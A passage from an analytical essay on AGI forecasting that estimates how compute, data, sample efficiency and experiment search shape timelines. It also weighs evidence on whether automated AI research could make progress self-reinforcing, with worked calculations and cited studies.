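2. Name the resource that runs out first on the way there, such as computation, data, money or experiments.
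3. Pick the efficiency that determines how much of that resource the event needs.
4. Work out how far a tenfold change in that efficiency would move the date.

For the second step, we need to know how fast the supply of each resource grows as well as how much is missing:

years to wait = log(amount needed ÷ amount available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose an AI needs 100 times today's effective compute and twice today's text. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the wait for it is 1.9 years. If text grows by 3 percent a year, as the amount on the web does, the wait for text is 23 years. Text runs out first, although the shortage of compute is 50 times larger. (The real wait would be much shorter, because developers can pay people to write more text or use extra computation to get more out of the text they have.)

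The fourth step uses the same formula with a ratio of ten:

at 3.6-fold growth a year: log 10 ÷ log 3.6 = 1.8 years

at 10.7-fold growth a year: log 10 ÷ log 10.7 = 1.0 years

Both rates come from Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast. The lower rate is close to the growth in physical computation alone, while the higher rate includes better algorithms. Overestimating the computation that AGI needs by a factor of ten therefore makes the forecast date about a year too late if algorithms keep improving, and nearly two years too late if they stop. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000, which shifts the date by four to seven years. That matters a lot for whether to expect AGI in 2030 or 2035, but hardly at all for whether to expect it this century.

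### Five events

| Event | What probably runs out first | Efficiency to measure | What a tenfold improvement is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI able to do a stated set of tasks | Training computation, if examples of the tasks are plentiful | Algorithmic | 1 to 1.8 years |
| AI cheaper than a worker | Money per hour of work | Algorithmic, for running the model, and energy | Up to about 2 years, or nothing if AI is already cheaper |
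| AI that learns a new job from a few weeks' experience | Experience of that job | Sample | No fixed number of years |
| Automated AI research | Experiments | Search | About 2 years |
| Pace of improvement after human level | Better software for the same chips | Algorithmic | Depends on how much AI speeds up research |

The first event depends on which tasks we choose. If they are all tasks that millions of people have already done on a computer, the training examples exist and the remaining question is who can afford the training run. If nobody has recorded some of the tasks, more computation may not help.

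For the second event, a tenfold change matters only if it moves the machine's hourly cost past the worker's wage. Byrnes's machine, which draws 1,000 times the brain's power, would cost about $11 an hour in electricity and hardware. If it can replace someone who earns $50 an hour, making it ten times cheaper doesn't bring the date forward. If it costs $110 an hour, the employer has to wait for the price to fall to $50. That takes about nine months if the price falls threefold each year, which is roughly the rate after researchers remove the effects of cheaper chips and competition.

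The third event needs experience in the job, which chip factories can't supply. Three weeks in a new job is 120 hours. A model that needs 100 times as much experience needs 12,000 hours, which is six years of one person's work or three weeks of work by 100 people. With ten times better sample efficiency, ten people would be enough for those three weeks. The improvement makes little difference in a call centre, where hundreds of people do the same job. But a job that only one person in the world does would still take more than half a year to learn.

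*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author Tom Cunningham works at METR, cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. A researcher with good judgement, human or not, needs fewer experiments to find an equally good method. According to the same paper, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so needing a tenth as many experiments is equivalent to 1.9 years of that growth.

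### Spreading the cost of training

Forecasters disagree most about whether AI needs to learn as efficiently as people do before it can replace them. Patel thinks it doesn't need to for common work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who would be old before they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model this way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

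Here is an example with made-up but plausible numbers. A company hires 500 experts for 400 hours each, at $100 an hour, to teach a model one office skill. This costs $20 million. A person takes half an hour over the task and earns $40 an hour, so each task costs $20 in wages. The model does it for $2, which saves $18. The company gets its money back after:

$20,000,000 ÷ $18 ≈ 1.1 million tasks

If customers use the skill a billion times, the teaching costs two cents per task. If they use it 10,000 times, it costs $2,000 per task, and the company would do better to leave the work to people.

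Now suppose the model learns from fewer examples, and the cost of teaching falls in proportion:

| Examples needed, compared with now | Cost of teaching | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $20 million | 1.1 million |
| A tenth | $2 million | 110,000 |
| A hundredth | $200,000 | 11,000 |
| A thousandth | $20,000 | 1,100 |

In this example, sample efficiency determines how rare a task can be and still be worth teaching, but improving it makes no difference to whether a company automates the most common tasks. The table also applies only if the task stays the same. If tax rules change every year and the company has to start again each time, it needs its million tasks within the year.

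The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency similarly argues that even if models stay a hundred times less data-efficient than people indefinitely, this won't prevent rapid automation. People would keep only the work where collecting the data, training the model and running it cost more than their wages, and where the tasks change faster than a model can learn them.

Patel thinks a lot of work is like that. Even software engineers, whose jobs AI is supposed to take first, deal every day with problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes each of them more useful.

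This is possible even if AI does nearly all of the work. Suppose an engineer spends 95 percent of their hours on common tasks and 5 percent on unusual ones. If AI takes over the common tasks, one engineer can do the unusual part of 20 jobs. Companies would then employ fewer engineers unless they wanted at least 20 times as much software. So Patel and the essay could both be right, since rapid automation of tasks doesn't have to mean fewer workers.

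### Does unusual work need a better way of learning?

An unusual problem may happen only once, so nobody can prepare examples of it beforehand. A person copes by learning on the job. Patel describes drafting an essay with a language model, whose suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs. They become useful as he rewrites them, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that Patel could fix much of the problem by putting more work into his tools. That seems right for a writer's style, which someone can describe in a few pages of notes, but it's less convincing for skills that people can't put into words.

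Patel (2025) also argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' behaviour is evidence against a human-like learner arriving soon. If they were close to one, it would make little sense to train skills into models one at a time. But a company that expects such a learner in three years can still make a lot of money from those skills before then. In the example above, a popular skill could pay for itself within weeks. So the companies' spending suggests that they don't expect a human-like learner in the next few months, but we can't infer much about 2029 from it.

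Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a much stronger conclusion, and in 2025 put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1 percent. Nobody knows how to make AI learn as efficiently as people, and Bouchard thinks an AI that can't couldn't do science, journalism or anything else that depends on understanding new ideas. One of Bouchard's examples is driving, which is routine work, yet driverless cars at the time still operated only in selected areas and with remote human support.

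Other people on the forum replied that a driverless taxi replaces a driver no matter how inefficiently it learned to drive. That's a good answer to whether AI can automate a particular job, but not to whether it can learn any job. Bouchard defines AGI by the ability to learn as people do, so the taxi isn't a counterexample to the forecast.

Byrnes largely agrees with Bouchard about what present AI lacks, and has pointed out that their views of it are compatible. But he expects the missing method to need very little computation, so he thinks AGI could arrive soon after the method is discovered, with little warning.

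What separates them is how likely the discovery is in any given year, and the size of the data gap tells us very little about that. If the chance is 5 percent a year, the discovery has a 30 percent chance of happening within seven years. For the seven-year figure to be below 0.1 percent, the yearly chance has to be less than about one in 7,000. This is hard to defend in a field that has produced both the Transformer and reasoning models within the past decade. Neither of them closed the gap, so they don't show that 5 percent is right, but they do make one in 7,000 look far too confident. (Bouchard could still say that the discovery would take many years to turn into AGI. Training models to reason, however, went from a new idea to a standard part of frontier models in about a year.)

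The tenfold test doesn't work for a missing discovery, because no steadily growing resource brings it closer by a known amount each year. Someone who thinks AGI requires such a discovery should give a range of dates wide enough to include both next year and the 2050s.

### What if there is nothing to learn from?

A better learner still needs something to learn from. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that people and machines get good at things by practising them, and that AI companies have no way to let their models practise most of what they want them to do. The web is full of writing about work but contains few records of the work itself. Programming is an exception, because the code is itself the work. For most other jobs, Reed compares the way we train models to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. For instance, he finds that Claude writes persuasive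 advice about the game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

A tenfold gain in sample efficiency doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because tests inside a data centre can show only whether an AI scores better on a test of running companies, not whether it has become better at running one. Even in programming, he notes, the maintainers of real projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark. Some facts, such as whether customers want a product, don't exist until someone tries to sell it.

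Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the best reply, which distinguishes a trained network from a learning method. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train networks to master either game. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. So AI researchers in a data centre would need to produce a method that learns jobs quickly, rather than a model that can already do every job, and then give it some data.

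Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the AI would have 300 years of experience. For a job that a person can learn in three months, this is about 1,300 times what a trainee gets. Models are estimated to need a hundred to a few thousand times as much experience as people to add a skill, so present methods might be enough for common jobs if employers allowed the recording. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, though, because a recording only shows what somebody else did, while a trainee gets corrections on their own mistakes.

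Employers may not allow it, because their records often give them an edge over competitors. Their staff also have little reason to help train their replacements. Forethought expects AI companies to get round this with large payments or exclusive deals, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosive improvement in AI software. A year seems short to negotiate so many contracts, but if Forethought is right about learning methods, this resistance only delays automation.

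Reed answers that nobody can develop a good general learning method without a wide variety of real problems to test it on. Researchers could check this by developing a method on mathematics and programming, then measuring how much experience it needs to learn specialised accounting software or a badly designed government computer system. If it learned those about as quickly as a person does, that would favour Forethought. If its gains disappeared outside mathematics and programming, Reed would be right that AI has to spread through the economy before it can become generally capable.

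### Can data-hungry systems do AI research?

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. The plan works only if systems that need a lot of data to learn can do research. There was much more evidence on this by late 2026 than a year earlier, but most came from the companies themselves.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company itself measured whether it had met the goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

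OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio shows how much work the company hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in looking advanced, but along with the news, its chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

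*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects Anthropic's figures:

- Staff who answered a survey estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- Each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

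The last figure is the most relevant, because choosing what to do next determines how many experiments research takes. The other two are weaker evidence, because lines of code measure volume and people are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. In a METR survey, technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

The best outside test so far is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and full web access. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in more detail than an ordinary reviewer.

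The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas close to those of the original researchers. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They also finished with hours to spare and more than half their model budget unspent.

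In the terms used here, the agents were poor at search. They had money for more trials but couldn't tell which ones were worth running, or when to start again. This fits Patel's distinction between common and unusual work, because the engineering resembles existing code while each research question is new. But it doesn't prove that poor sample efficiency was the cause. Failing to spend a budget or ignoring a page limit looks more like a bad habit that ordinary training could fix.

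Two papers are also a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't explain the result. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them.

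If newer agents start to convince the original researchers on questions like these, without needing far fewer examples to learn a skill, then AI can do research without learning like a person. If agents instead keep improving at engineering and automatically scored tasks while experts keep rejecting their answers to open questions, that would confirm Patel's worry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the first outcome. He writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he reluctantly believes AI research will be automated end to end, and he has put a 60 percent chance on an AI being able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

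### When does progress start to feed itself?

Even fully automated research wouldn't necessarily make AI improve faster and faster, since good ideas may become harder to find as AI gets better at finding them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models both effects and finds that which one is stronger can change at any level of AI ability. Progress can therefore be fast without being self-reinforcing, and it can become self-reinforcing before anyone notices a speed-up.

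*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* turns this into a condition that we can check against data. With the number of people and chips held fixed, progress accelerates if:

return to research × research gain per point × points per gain in efficiency > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. The paper takes algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have each tripled every year, so the return is 1. Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The last factor is about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. So each point has to increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. At that rate, 7 points nearly triple research effort, which is roughly what the next tripling of efficiency requires.

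The actual gain appears to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is 9 percent per point. Based on the answers to METR's survey, the gain is 2 to 4 percent. Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't self-sustaining yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

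That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. We can repeat the calculation with two of the other published rates:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain per point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han, small models) | 37 percent |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 15 percent |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 7 percent |

At Ho's rate, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough. There are good reasons to doubt that we have reached that stage. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models internally rose 100-fold in six months. And if half of the progress depended on scale and disappeared once training runs stopped growing, the paper's 15 percent would become 31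 percent. But the range in the table is too wide for the survey results to settle the matter. A better measurement of algorithmic efficiency would help this forecast far more than a better estimate of the brain's efficiency.

Acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose AI is good at improving only one part of training, which takes half of the computation. Even if AI eliminated that part's computation, the total would fall only by half. AI will probably help most where a program can check the result automatically, so progress may come in spurts that end when the remaining work is the kind AI does badly.

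Sample efficiency matters here too. Today's models learned about the Transformer from the millions of articles, tutorials and programs people have written about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A system that learns inefficiently may therefore be worse at using its own inventions than at using ours, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". The system can write its own teaching material, but this takes time and computation. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made an explosion in AI software take more than twice as long.

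The gap in sample efficiency might also close during such a period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow abilities could improve much faster than the broad ones for a while. But an AI that was only good at improving algorithms might still discover a learning method that needs few examples, and the broad abilities could then follow quickly.

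In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and people with a strong forecasting record gave 8 percent. If the starting rate is 10.7-fold a year, that speedup would cut the time for a tenfold gain from about a year to four months, and an error of a factor of 10,000 in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would shift a forecast by only about 16 months. AI companies could improve these forecasts by randomly assigning some research teams a new model and others the previous one, then measuring how much more the first group gets done.
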